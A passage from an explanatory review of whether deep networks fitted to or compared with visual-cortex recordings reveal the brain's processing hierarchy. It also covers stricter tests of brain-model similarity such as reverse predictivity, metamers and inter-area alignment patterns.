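- In an entailment hierarchy, the features of the earlier area are a necessary stage in producing those of the later area, so a good model of V4 has to contain a good model of V1.
- In an integration hierarchy, later areas combine information from larger parts of the image.

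A network can have one kind of hierarchy without the others. For example, two units might each compute their output from the pixels in a single step, one from a small patch and the other from the whole image. They would form an integration hierarchy but not a compositional or entailment hierarchy.

St-Yves and colleagues trained networks on the Natural Scenes Dataset, using 213,000 trials from all eight participants and 29,597 voxels in V1 to V4. One network had a single chain of layers and learned to predict all four areas together. The other had four branches, each trained separately on one area. Each voxel's readout could use layers throughout its chain or branch, so both designs could have learned all three kinds of hierarchy.

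Neither network was purely response-optimised, because both began with two layers from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. These layers stayed fixed during the main training. Training them from random weights was also possible, but the pretrained layers gave slightly better predictions.

The single-branch network predicted responses to new photographs better than a full AlexNet did in about 80% of voxels, averaged across participants, and in more than 68% of voxels in every participant. It was also more accurate in more than 76% of each person's voxels on artificial images such as gratings, noise and single words, although it had trained only on photographs. These percentages don't measure how much better its predictions were. Depending on the person and the brain area, the brain-trained networks explained between 37% and 78% of the explainable variance.

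The four-branch network predicted brain activity about as well as the other network. Each was the better predictor in roughly half the voxels in V1, V2 and V3, and the four-branch network was better in 68% of the voxels in V4.

### Equal predictions from different steps

After finding that the networks predicted similarly, St-Yves and colleagues looked for each kind of hierarchy. Both networks had an integration hierarchy, because the part of the image that drove a voxel grew from V1 to V4.

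To look for a compositional hierarchy, they split each network's layers into a lower and an upper half and measured how much of the prediction depended on the lower half:

u = 1 − r²_upper / r²

Here *r* is the accuracy of the full model, and *r*_upper is its accuracy with the lower layers' readout weights set to zero. If accuracy drops from 0.50 to 0.40, then *u* is 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 36%. In a compositional hierarchy, *u* should be large for V1 and shrink towards V4.

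To test for entailment, the researchers took a network trained to predict one area, froze its features, and fitted new readouts for the other areas. If V4's features are built from V1's, a network trained on V4 should also predict V1 well, but one trained on V1 should do worse on V4. To test AlexNet and the single-branch network, they first trained a separate network to copy each one's predictions for each area. They summarised the results in an index that is 1 for strict entailment and 0 for none.

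| | AlexNet | Single branch | Four branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger receptive fields in later areas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dependence on lower layers, V1 to V4 | About 60% falling to 30% | About 60% falling to 30% | About 75% in V1–V3, over 90% in V4 |
| Entailment index | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The four-branch network relied on its lower layers even more for V4 than for V1, whereas a compositional hierarchy would produce the reverse. Entailment would require its features for V4 to contain those for V1, and they did not. A network can therefore predict activity in V1 to V4 this accurately without either kind of hierarchy.

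The two brain-trained networks also made very similar predictions voxel by voxel. Their predictions correlated more strongly with each other than with AlexNet's, even though AlexNet and the single-branch network had the same kinds of hierarchy. Training on brain data rather than labels thus affected a network's predictions more than having a hierarchy did. Evidence about the processing steps may lie in very small differences between predictions, which barely affect an average score.

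### How much the tie can show

The four-branch network had many more adjustable weights, so its extra capacity might have made up for a less suitable design. St-Yves and colleagues checked this by comparing networks of equal capacity, and neither design had a clear advantage across the four areas.

The four-branch network's lead in V4 is not strong evidence against a hierarchy either. It had a branch trained on V4 alone, while the single-branch network was trained on all four areas together. V4 supplied only 3,975 of the 29,597 voxels, about 13%, so the single-branch network may have adapted mostly to the other three areas.

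Both networks also left at least 22% of the explainable variance unexplained, and often much more. Predicting the rest might require a hierarchy, in which case the tie would disappear as models improved. All four branches also started from the same early AlexNet features. The experiment therefore shows that the areas don't need a common sequence of steps after those layers, but it doesn't test whether they need the same early features.

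AlexNet is a weak baseline for judging whether the brain-trained networks are unusually accurate. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) compared several models on recordings from macaque neurons. An AlexNet trained to resist adversarial perturbations predicted V1 and V2 responses better than an ordinarily trained one. In V1, a set of hand-built filters for orientation and spatial frequency did much better than any of the learned networks. Yerxa and colleagues also note that newer architectures predict neural responses only slightly better, so AlexNet's ordinary training may be a bigger weakness than its older architecture.

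St-Yves and colleagues included a model with hand-built filters, and their brain-trained networks matched or beat it in all but one combination of person and area. A stronger learned baseline could still have reduced the 80% figure, but it would not have affected the argument about hierarchy, which depends on comparing one-branch and four-branch networks.

That argument concerns what a network needs for prediction, not how the brain is wired. Removing the V1 branch from the four-branch network would leave its predictions for V2, V3 and V4 unchanged, whereas inactivating V1 in animals greatly reduces activity in all three areas. St-Yves and colleagues therefore call the network's implication about anatomy "obviously wrong". They still consider it plausible that V1 to V4 serve several independent functions instead of being successive stages of one. The networks' equal fit is compatible with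 that possibility but doesn't favour it. fMRI may also hide some relevant evidence, since its slow signal mixes the first wave of activity through the visual areas with later feedback.

### Nine architectures after reweighting

Ties also occur when researchers leave a network's internal weights unchanged and adjust only how much each feature counts. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine CNN architectures with fMRI responses from human IT. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.24 million to 138 million weights. Twenty-four people were scanned while viewing 62 images of faces, bodies, objects and places.

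Storrs and colleagues measured the match by representational similarity. They reduced each layer to the 100 dimensions that varied most across a separate set of 3,020 photographs. They found the weights on these dimensions that best reproduced the distances between images in IT, then combined the layers in the same way. They tested every fit on images and people not used to choose the weights.

This reweighting can correct a network that has the right features in the wrong proportions, such as one whose edge detectors mostly respond to vertical edges, but it can't add a new feature.

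For networks trained to recognise objects, reweighting within layers raised the share of explainable variance they explained from about 21% to 48%, which Storrs and colleagues report as a 124% improvement. Before reweighting, 8 of the 36 pairs of architectures differed in fit by more than the normal variation between people, and afterwards none did. In V1, the number fell from 10 pairs to none.

Neither depth nor accuracy at object recognition predicted which networks matched IT best. Before reweighting, architectures that matched IT relatively well with random weights also tended to match it well after training (a correlation of 0.49). After reweighting, the correlation fell to 0.07, so reweighting had apparently removed most of the information about architecture from the scores.

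Although the nine networks tied, only three matched a new person's data about as well as other people's data did, so not all of them were complete models of IT. The experiment might also have missed real differences between the networks, because it used only 62 images, each showing an isolated object on a grey background. All nine networks share a basic design, in which signals pass forward through many layers of local filters. Storrs and colleagues conclude that these common properties matter more than the differences. That is a reasonable reading, but the result is equally compatible with the measure being too flexible to detect differences that matter.

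### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test whether a comparison method can detect such differences by replacing the brain with a network whose design they know. They generate "recordings" from this network, compare several candidate networks with them, and check whether the correct one fits best.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, did this with six architectures: three CNNs (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet-18), the recurrent network CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. They used each in turn as the target. The candidates included a network with the target's architecture, in most cases trained from different random weights. They sampled 3,000 units from each target layer and used 3,200 images of synthetic objects. They added no noise, so the test was much easier than it would be with a real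 brain.

With ridge regression, the correct architecture had the highest median score for most target layers. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S, a different architecture scored higher. In one case, CORnet-S predicted ResNet-18 better than another ResNet-18 did. A researcher who did not know the target's architecture would have concluded that it had recurrent connections, which ResNet-18 lacks.

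Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ranked the correct architecture first for every target tested, though sometimes by a small margin. CKA can't reweight a candidate's features to resemble the target, which was an advantage here.

Han and colleagues then tested whether they could tell if a target was a CNN or a transformer. They compared 12 CNNs and 14 transformers with three targets, leaving out each target's own architecture, which is closer to real research, where no candidate is an exact copy of the brain. The scores of the two families overlapped across many layers. For a ResNet-34 target, the families' scores did not differ significantly in seven layers with CKA and six with regression. A researcher who tested only one CNN and one transformer could easily have picked the wrong family.

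In the same study, which used regression, AlexNet predicted macaque recordings about as well as it predicted the activations of another AlexNet. This suggests that even a network with the brain's own architecture might not fit the recordings noticeably better than other networks, although the comparison is rough because neurons and artificial units differ in many ways.

Han and colleagues report scores for each layer but no overall recovery rate. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) provide one for human behaviour. They used 4.5 million judgements from a task in which people see three images and choose the odd one out. For each of 20 vision networks, they fitted a matrix that transformed its final features so that similarities between images predicted people's choices. They also added noise to make each network's choices as variable as people's.

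Each fitted network then generated artificial choices, and Avitan and Golan fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch. If the method worked, the network that had generated the choices should have predicted new ones best. They repeated this 600 times for each dataset size. Guessing would have identified the right network 5% of the time.

| Artificial choices used for fitting | Correct network identified |
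|---|---|
| Thousands | Under 20% |
| 100,000 | Under 50% |
| 4.2 million | Under 80% |

The errors were systematic, in that a ResNet-50 that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions often fit the data best even when another network had generated them. Limiting every network to 500 dimensions, so that each had the same number of weights to fit, did not help. Grouping the networks by type did not help much either. With 4.2 million choices, the method identified the correct kind of training 73.7% of the time and distinguished CNNs from transformers 70.3% of the time.

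A network could predict its own choices less accurately than a rival did because it had to learn its transformation again from the artificial data. Avitan and Golan found that networks were harder to identify if the original fit to human choices had changed their representation a lot. A rival that starts out closer to human judgements may need less adjustment, so it can learn the target more easily than the network that produced it.

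On the real human judgements, several of the 20 networks came close to the noise ceiling, and no network was significantly better than all the others. The simulations show why such a tie is hard to interpret, but they do not give an error rate for brain recordings. Avitan and Golan point out that neural data consist of many continuous measurements instead of single choices, so the problem could be more or less severe there. They also note that their simulations always included the true model among the candidates, which is never the case with a brain.

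These tests fitted only a readout or a transformation of the final features. Training a network's internal weights on brain data gives it even more freedom, so we have no reason to expect the right design to be easier to identify. For example, the networks with one branch and four branches fit the brain equally well.

### More varied images

The problem may still be solvable. A response pattern that many networks can produce for one set of images may be difficult to produce for a wider set, as with the synthetic images in Ren and Bashivan's V4 study.

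Han and colleagues measured how far the correct architecture stood out with different images, using

(s_match − s_other) / (s_match + s_other)

where s_match is the correct architecture's score and s_other is the average score of the rest. Photographs and synthetic objects separated the architectures better than textures and noise did, even in early layers. But there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with 3,000 or more of each other kind, so the number of images may explain part of the difference.

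A varied set of images doesn't necessarily distinguish between models. Yerxa and colleagues divided their macaque data by type of image and found that the models mostly did well and badly on the same types. All of them tended to predict V2 responses better for textures than for matched noise, and their predictions of V4 responses got worse as the researchers scrambled more of a photograph's structure. The most useful images are those for which the models make different predictions, and Avitan and Golan recommend choosing images that way.

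### Readouts with less freedom

Another remedy is to restrict the readout so that the match depends more on the network itself. When Avitan and Golan allowed less fitting, or none, they identified the correct network more often, but the networks predicted human choices much less accurately. Choosing the method that predicts best therefore tends to make it harder to identify the correct network.

Yerxa and colleagues instead limited how many of a network's units the readout could use to predict each neuron, from 5 to 1,000. In V1, a network trained on object recognition was clearly better than one with random weights when the readout could use few units. The random network came close only when the readout could use hundreds. A readout can thus piece together a neuron's response from features that individually have little to do with it, but only if it uses many of them.

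This is good evidence that a restricted readout can reveal the effect of training, but weaker evidence that it can decide between two well-trained networks, which is harder. A restricted readout can also give the right network a poor score. Storrs and colleagues point out that fMRI and electrodes may over-represent some of the brain's features, so even a perfect model of IT might need reweighting to match the measurements. The best restriction would allow only the distortions that measurement introduces, but researchers don't know exactly what those are.

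### Known wiring

Anatomy can rule out networks that responses alone can't. It counts against the four-branch network, because V2 depends on V1 in the brain. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested how much a wiring map helps when researchers know the true circuit. They used a simulation of a young zebrafish that turns and swims in response to moving stripes, and tried to recover the 36-unit circuit that links its vision to its movements.

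A language model wrote and revised the code for hundreds of candidate models, guided by how well each predicted the circuit's activity. One search had no other constraints. In another, the researchers told the language model how the circuit was organised and which connections existed, but not how strong the connections were or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. They trained all the models on three patterns of motion and kept a fourth for testing. The best model from each search had these errors, with activity measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

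| | No wiring information | With wiring information |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, familiar motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Activity, new motion | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| Effective connections between units | 8.33 | 0.26 |

Without the wiring information, the search found a nearly perfect predictor that failed on the new pattern. The predictor had replaced signals from an earlier stage of the circuit with connections among the later units, and the simulated fish has no such connections. When the search was given the wiring information, which specified only which connections exist, it recovered their sign and relative strength.

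The best unconstrained model did unusually poorly on the new pattern. The 50 best models from that search had a median error of only 0.008 on new motion, but their median error in the connections was 7.58, almost as high as the best model's. A model could therefore generalise fairly well and still have the wrong wiring, which suggests that testing on new stimuli can't fully replace anatomical evidence.

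Lueckmann and colleagues also showed that the true circuit can score poorly if the model's inputs are incomplete. When models had to predict activity from past activity alone, without the visual signals, the true circuit did worse than a simple average. This was because its activity died away without input, while the average stayed close to the level that the moving stripes had maintained.

The simulation was a favourable case, with a small circuit, no measurement noise and every unit observed. The wiring information also supplied part of the answer by specifying which connections were absent. Even so, the simulation supports the idea that a map of connections can be useful before anyone has measured their strengths.

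Responses can also determine some features of a circuit but not others. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (2020) describes the set of connection strengths that could produce given responses. Some connections are certain across that set, and in simulated networks their signs matched the theory's predictions. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (2021) gives a similarly optimistic view of recovering circuits in detail, and describes the retina as still one of the best-understood regions of the brain.

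Human visual cortex is much further from meeting these conditions, because researchers have no map of the connections between the neurons in a voxel. Anatomy can still rule out a network in which V2 doesn't depend on V1, but many networks would pass that test. In mice, the MICrONS reconstruction constrains networks in far more detail.

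## Stricter tests of similarity to the brain

A wiring map is one way to choose among networks that predict a brain area equally well. Another is to require more than accurate prediction of the brain's responses. Since 2022, researchers have developed tests of whether a network matches a brain as closely as a second brain does, contains no features that the brain lacks, reproduces the relations between brain areas, or keeps working when brain activity replaces part of the network's own activity.

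The networks in these studies learned from images, videos or captions, or kept their random starting weights. None learned from brain recordings, so the results don't show whether fitting a network to such recordings would help it pass the tests. Researchers could run most of the tests on fitted networks, though, and in several cases the fitting method suggests how a network would do.

### Another brain as the standard

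Two people's brains usually match each other less closely than the noise ceiling allows, so *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* proposes judging networks by how closely brains match each other. A network passes if its behaviour and internal activity are indistinguishable from a brain's, allowing for natural variation between individuals. To test a network against one brain area, researchers choose a similarity measure and check whether the network matches that area in one person as well as the same area in another person does.

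*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of 47 networks with activity in 19 visual areas of the human brain. The fMRI recordings came from ten people who had watched over a thousand three-second videos. The networks included CNNs trained to name objects, networks trained to match images with captions, and several video networks. For each area, the researchers chose each network's best layer using the training videos, then scored that layer on 102 new videos.

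They calculated two reference levels. For the lower one, they used one person's activity in an area to predict another's. For the higher one, they used the average activity of nine people to predict the tenth person's. Averaging removes much of the measurement noise, so the second level is substantially higher.

The best networks reached or passed the person-to-person level in almost every area when scored by linear prediction, but they did not when scored by representational similarity. On that second measure, the highest-scoring network, a version of V-JEPA 2, which learns from unlabelled video, reached 57% of the person-to-person level in V1, 86% in V6, and only 30% in the fusiform face complex.

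The linear prediction test is also easier to pass than it sounds. Noise in one person's fMRI responses makes them poor predictors of another person's, while a network's features contain no noise. For that reason alone, a network can predict a person's responses better than another person's brain does. Höfling and colleagues suggest that the higher reference level may be a more meaningful target.

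The researchers also asked how many networks tied for first place. They resampled the ten participants many times to find the range in which the top network's average score would probably fall (a 95% confidence interval), and called any network whose average lay inside that range "effectively equivalent" to the best one. Most areas had several such networks, and the best-aligned networks differed widely in architecture, training images and training goal. This definition is loose because some people give clearer data than others. Clearer data raises every network's score for those people, which widens the range even if one network beats another in all ten participants. Comparing the networks person by person might break some ties.

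*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) breaks down the prediction error of many networks into parts. One part depends on how a network spreads its variation across dimensions, and another on how well those dimensions line up with the neural responses. Several different combinations gave a similarly low error, so networks can predict the responses about equally well with a linear fit for different reasons.

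### How flexible the comparison should be

Researchers who use another brain as the standard still have to choose how to map one set of responses onto the other. A one-to-one match between units is too rigid, because even two people's brains don't have the same number of neurons, but a very flexible map could make almost any two systems look alike. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, look for the strictest set of maps that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, and then use that set to compare networks with brains.

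A good set of maps should make the same area look alike across animals and different areas look different. To measure both at once, Thobani and colleagues used the silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where *a* is the average dissimilarity between an area in one animal and the same area in the others, and *b* is its average dissimilarity to other areas. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A map that is too rigid raises *a*, and one that is too flexible lowers *b*, so both reduce the score.

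Thobani and colleagues began with a simulated population of AlexNet copies, each trained from different random weights. A linear map between two copies worked very well on the sums that units compute but only moderately on their outputs, because the nonlinear step that turns sums into outputs had distorted the relation. The researchers therefore built a map that undoes this step, applies a linear map, and then reapplies the step. It predicted one copy from another better than ridge regression did, and also separated the layers better.

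An approximate version of this map gave the best predictions in recordings from 31 mice. In human fMRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), it did no better than ridge regression, perhaps because each voxel blends too many neurons for the nonlinear step to be detectable. Matching individual units did worse than ridge regression on both criteria, in mice and in people. For fMRI, the ordinary linear readout seems about as flexible as it needs to be to account for differences between people.

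Thobani and colleagues test prediction in both directions. Two brains can each be used to predict the other's responses, so a network that works like a brain should also be predictable from one. They compared networks with higher visual areas in the NSD data. Some of the networks had an extra training goal that makes neighbouring units respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in cortex tend to. Predicting the brain from the networks hardly separated these from the others, but predicting the networks from the brain separated them strongly and favoured networks with an intermediate strength of that goal. Those networks had also best reproduced the layout of visual cortex in earlier work, which makes the result more credible.

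### Features that the brain cannot predict

Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto built a test that uses this reverse direction, which can expose the features that a linear readout ignores. In *Reverse Predictivity*, they used recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT) to predict the activity of each unit in a network. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), an earlier summary of the work, describes recordings from 288 sites in two monkeys. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the researchers used 1,320 realistic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, and 300 more of the same objects as outlines, drawings and other stylised forms.

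Networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained units whose responses could not be predicted from IT neurons. In contrast, Muzellec and Kar could predict each monkey's neurons equally well from the other's. They conclude that the asymmetry between networks and IT reflects a real mismatch, and Kar suggests that networks partly rely on "internal strategies that the brain may not use".

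The 288 sites are a tiny sample of IT, so the neurons that would have predicted a given unit may be missing. The symmetry between monkeys doesn't fully rule this out, because two small samples of the same area should predict each other about equally well in both directions, however much each leaves out. The evidence from behaviour is more persuasive. Muzellec and Kar found that the units IT could predict were also more relevant to behaviour, and York University reports that they predicted human behaviour better. If missing neurons were the whole explanation, the units IT couldn't predict should have been just as relevant to behaviour.

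Reverse prediction has a weakness of its own, since a network can score well by representing very little. In the earlier ten-neuron example, the network that represented only brightness would be perfectly predictable from the brain, although it has no information about animals. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show how this can matter in practice. They trained ResNet-50 networks without labels and added a penalty,

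λ|α − α̂|

where α describes how steeply variation falls from one dimension to the next, as in the study by Lima and colleagues, α̂ is the value the researchers want, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used no brain data in training. Reverse prediction of the chosen layer from 168 sites in macaque IT rose from 12% to 29% of the variance.

Forward prediction fell. To combine the two directions, the researchers used the score

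2FR / (F + R)

in which F is the forward score and R the reverse score. It rose from about 20% to 31%. Kostousov and colleagues describe the forward loss as modest, but if these rounded figures describe the same networks, forward prediction dropped from half or more of the variance to about a third. The largest reverse gain also came with α between 1.2 and 1.6, steeper than the value of about 1 that researchers have reported for visual cortex, and the networks' activity had become concentrated in fewer dimensions. The brain could predict these networks better partly, it seems, because there was less in them to predict.

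This test would be especially informative for neurally fitted networks, because fitting usually rewards only forward prediction. A fine-tuned network starts with all the features it learned for naming objects, and the brain-matching error does not remove those that the readout ignores. A response-optimised network has no object task to preserve, so it might contain fewer of these ignored features. Khosla and Wehbe's finding that their networks needed little data from a new person suggests this, although they did not try to predict the networks from the brain.

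### Missing dimensions

A network can also lack something that the brain represents, and an average score may hide this. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) developed a way to identify which parts of a brain area's response a network recovers. They applied it to areas from V1 to V4, using 515 NSD images that all eight participants had seen at least three times.

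For each area, they split the repeated responses into two halves and predicted one half from the other. A pattern across voxels that survives this in many different splits is a reliable dimension of the response, even if it accounts for little of the variance. They gave each dimension a weight, ω, for how consistently it reappeared. They then predicted the area from a network, or from another person's brain, and measured how far each reliable dimension lay within the range of patterns that the predictions could produce. This coverage, *c*, is 1 if the dimension lies entirely within that range and 0 if it lies entirely outside. For the *k* most reliable dimensions, the overall score is

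(ω₁c₁ + … + ωₖcₖ) / (ω₁ + … + ωₖ)

If two dimensions have weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and coverages of 1 and 0.5, the score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

Predictions from another person's brain scored 0.96 on the most reliable dimension and 0.87 on the top ten. To test the method on networks, Nakamura and colleagues found 29 pairs in which a pretrained network and one with random weights had the same architecture and predicted an area almost equally well. In 23 pairs, the two networks' coverage differed by more than is usual for two equally accurate brains, and in 21 the pretrained network covered more.

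The method can therefore distinguish between networks with equal prediction accuracy, but telling a trained network from a random one is a fairly easy test, and the study doesn't show that the method can choose between two good networks. A high score means that the predictions vary along the right dimensions, but they may still be inaccurate along some of them. Nakamura and colleagues warn against reading a high score as evidence that a whole network is brain-like.

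Training on squared error favours the largest dimensions of the response, so it may lose small but reliable ones. Comparing a fitted network's coverage before and after fine-tuning would show whether this happens.

### Images that only the network confuses

Two systems that represent the same things should also be insensitive to the same differences between images. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested this in 2023 with model metamers, which are different images that produce nearly the same activity in a network. To make one, they recorded a layer's activity for a natural image, then adjusted the pixels of a noise image until the layer's activity nearly matched. If a network is insensitive only to differences that people also disregard, people should still recognise its metamers. But people usually could not name the object in metamers made from the late layers of standard networks. Training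 networks to resist adversarial perturbations made their metamers easier to recognise.

These networks were trained on perceptual tasks, not brain responses. The test needs only a network and some volunteers, with no scanner, so it would be a cheap way to check networks already fitted to brain data. Thobani and colleagues point out that metamers may also differ between individual animals. A small mismatch with one person would therefore be weak evidence, but if hardly anyone can recognise an image, the mismatch is well beyond the normal variation between people.

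### Relations between brain areas

Every brain area resembles some areas more than others. For example, V1 in one person is most like V1 in another, somewhat less like V2, and even less like later areas. Höfling and colleagues call this profile an alignment pattern and argue that a good model of an area should reproduce it. They measured how similar a region in one person was to each of the 19 areas in another person, measured the same similarities for a network layer, and correlated the two lists.

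Suppose V1 in one brain scores 1.0 against V1 in another brain, and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 against three other areas. A network layer that scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.1 against the same areas has a pattern that correlates perfectly with V1's, even though its scores are only half as high. A layer that scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 matches V1 equally well, but its pattern has a correlation of −0.91 with V1's. Because the correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, Höfling and colleagues required a network to do well on both the ordinary score and the pattern.

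The patterns were very consistent across people and differed between areas. In six areas, they also resembled anatomical connections, measured in brain scans of 1,065 other people, more than chance would predict. By representational similarity, every network resembled people's brains less than those brains resembled each other. The V-JEPA networks had the highest ordinary scores overall, but their patterns matched the brain's poorly in most areas. Requiring networks to meet both criteria sharply reduced the number of candidates in most areas.

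With linear prediction, the V-JEPA networks matched V1 and higher visual areas about equally well. Höfling and colleagues argue that a good model of V1 shouldn't match them equally well, because features become more complex along the visual hierarchy. A layer that contains V1's features plus many others would produce this result, so similar scores across areas and a low reverse-prediction score may often have the same cause.

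St-Yves and colleagues ran a closely related test, the entailment test, on brain-fitted networks. They did not compare the results with how well one person's areas predict another's, a comparison that Höfling and colleagues' method adds. Some fitted networks would fail at their final layer because of how they are built. For example, the mouse model by Wang and colleagues predicts V1 and five higher areas from the same set of features, so that set can't have the profile of any one area. A fairer test would examine the model's earlier stages or its predicted responses.

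### Changes from one image to another

*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) compares how brains and networks respond to a change in an image. Replacing a hammer with a dog, for example, changes whether the object is alive. If a brain and a network treat that change in the same way, translating the change in brain activity into network activity should give the same result as the change in the network itself.

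To describe the changes, Kamitani used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate AI model assigns to an image or its caption. Let Δ be the difference between two images' embeddings along one property, such as animacy. Linear maps Φ_B and Φ_M turn Δ into a predicted change in the brain and in the network, and another linear map, η, translates brain activity into network activity. The score is

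‖η(Φ_B Δ) − Φ_M Δ‖ / (the same quantity with the image pairs shuffled)

averaged over all pairs, and then averaged with the equivalent score for translating from network to brain. A score of 0 means that the two routes agree perfectly and 1 means that they agree no better than chance.

Kamitani applied this to fMRI from five people and to three networks trained on image tasks (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer), with three embeddings. Agreement on simple visual properties was highest between early visual areas and shallow layers, while agreement on animacy and real-world size was highest between higher visual areas and deep layers. Kamitani chose the method using one participant's data and found the same pattern in the other four.

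Across all three embeddings, animacy had much the best score. But two of the embeddings contained too little information about several of the other properties to test them properly. DreamSim, an embedding designed to reflect how similar images look to people, was adequate for all six, and with DreamSim alone the lead of animacy nearly disappears:

| Property | Average of three embeddings | DreamSim only |
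|---|---|---|
| Animacy | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Texture energy | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Spatial frequency | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Luminance | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Curvilinearity | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Real-world size | 0.72 | 0.59 |

Brains and networks seem to share some kinds of change more than others, but which kinds they share most depends on how researchers describe the changes. Kamitani also inferred the changes from differences between separate photographs, so participants never saw an object change. He notes that a sharper test would need recordings made with controlled changes to the images.

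### Running a network on brain activity

All the tests so far compare patterns of activity. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, tested whether a network can recognize objects when brain activity replaces the activity of one of its layers. If V4 corresponds to a layer, putting V4's activity into that layer should lead the network to name the object the person or monkey was looking at.

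They used VGG-16, a CNN trained to name objects. For each brain area and layer, they fitted a linear map from the brain's responses to the layer's activity for the same images. They then used this map to convert brain responses to new images into layer activity. They put this activity into the layer and ran the remaining layers as usual, without giving the network the new images.

In two human fMRI datasets, activity from every visual area led to correct answers more often than chance. Standard classifiers applied directly to the same fMRI data did no better than chance, so the network's remaining layers contributed useful knowledge about objects. The method also worked to some extent for categories that were not in the data used to fit the map.

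With the usual prediction score, Sexton and Love found the familiar pattern in recordings from macaque V4 and IT, in which V4, the earlier area, matched earlier layers and IT matched later ones. Surprisingly, when they ran the network on brain activity, activity from every area, including human V1, worked best in the later layers.

They suggest that IT sends information about the object back to earlier areas. In the macaque data, V4's overall firing began to predict IT's before IT's began to predict V4's, as expected if signals first travel forward. But for the information that helped the network reach the right answer, IT began to predict V4 first, and the influence ran both ways only later.

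A simpler explanation is that noisy recordings can't supply the detail that an early layer needs, whereas a late layer needs only a rough indication of the category. Sexton and Love reply that when they put a compressed version of the image's pixels through the same procedure, the earliest layers worked best, so the method doesn't inherently favor late ones. They also found that when they added random noise to an early layer, the following layers tended to remove it. However, the pixel data had no measurement noise, and random noise is easier to remove than the systematic errors of an imperfect map. The experiment is good evidence that V1 recordings contain some information about object categories, but weaker evidence that V1 functions like a late layer.

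A response-optimised network has no output for classifying objects, so researchers would have to add one before running this test. Co-trained networks are better suited to it, such as the one Safarani and colleagues trained on macaque V1, which has both a layer matched to V1 and an object classifier above it. If recorded V1 activity could replace that layer more successfully than it replaces the same layer in an ordinary network, the training would have done more than improve the network's predictions of V1 activity.

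Researchers can also test a network by using it to control neurons. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial perturbations. The two predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well. The researchers then used each network to design sets of images that should drive a neural site to a series of response levels, and showed them to the same monkey. The networks differed greatly in how well they controlled the responses. Hitting a series of levels is harder than finding one image that excites a neuron strongly, which may be why this test separated the networks when ordinary prediction could not.

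### Where the tests disagree

The V-JEPA networks do very well when judged against how well one person's brain predicts another's, but poorly when judged against the pattern across areas. Both results would make sense if the networks contain most of what each area represents, along with much else. Whether a network is "as good as another brain" therefore depends on the test, even within one dataset.

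Researchers also disagree about linear prediction. Höfling and colleagues consider it too permissive, while Thobani and colleagues found that ridge regression was the best of the methods they tried for telling human visual areas apart. They differ partly because Höfling and colleagues used it in only one direction, to predict brains from networks. Thobani and colleagues also argue that accurate prediction and the ability to identify a mechanism need not conflict. Avitan and Golan had found that they do, since more flexible fitting made it harder to recognise the network that had generated the data. But Thobani and colleagues tested whether a method can tell one brain area from another, while Avitan and Golan tested whether it can tell the right model of a system from a wrong one. A method could easily separate V1 from V4 and still be unable to choose between two networks that both predict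 V4.

Kamitani's results and those of Sexton and Love seem to conflict on whether early visual areas correspond to early layers. Kamitani scored simple properties such as luminance separately from animacy, so V1's strength on simple properties could show up in the results. Sexton and Love counted only information that helps to name an object, which is probably a small part of what V1 represents. A fitted network could match either kind of information without matching the other. V1's largest signals concern simple visual properties, so training a network to predict V1 voxels mainly rewards fitting those, and the network may miss the faint object signals that Sexton and Love detected.

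## When a good fit counts as a shared computation

Tests of similarity to the brain can disagree partly because researchers use "the same computation" in at least three senses. It can mean that two systems give the same output for every input, or that they pass through the same intermediate representations in the same order. It can also mean that they share a causal organisation, so that changing a part of one system has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the other. A high prediction score is much better evidence for the first than for the other two.

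### Two ways to sort a list

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that scientists need to understand an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations the system uses and the steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

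Two programs can sort the list 3, 1, 4, 2 in different ways. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and moves it left to its place among the numbers before it, so the list becomes 1, 3, 4, 2 and then 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort sorts each half of the list and then combines the halves, so the list becomes 1, 3, 2, 4 and then 1, 2, 3, 4. The programs agree at the computational level, since they return the same answer for any list, but they differ at the algorithmic level. A person who merge-sorts numbered cards by hand uses the same algorithm as a computer running merge sort, but with a different implementation.

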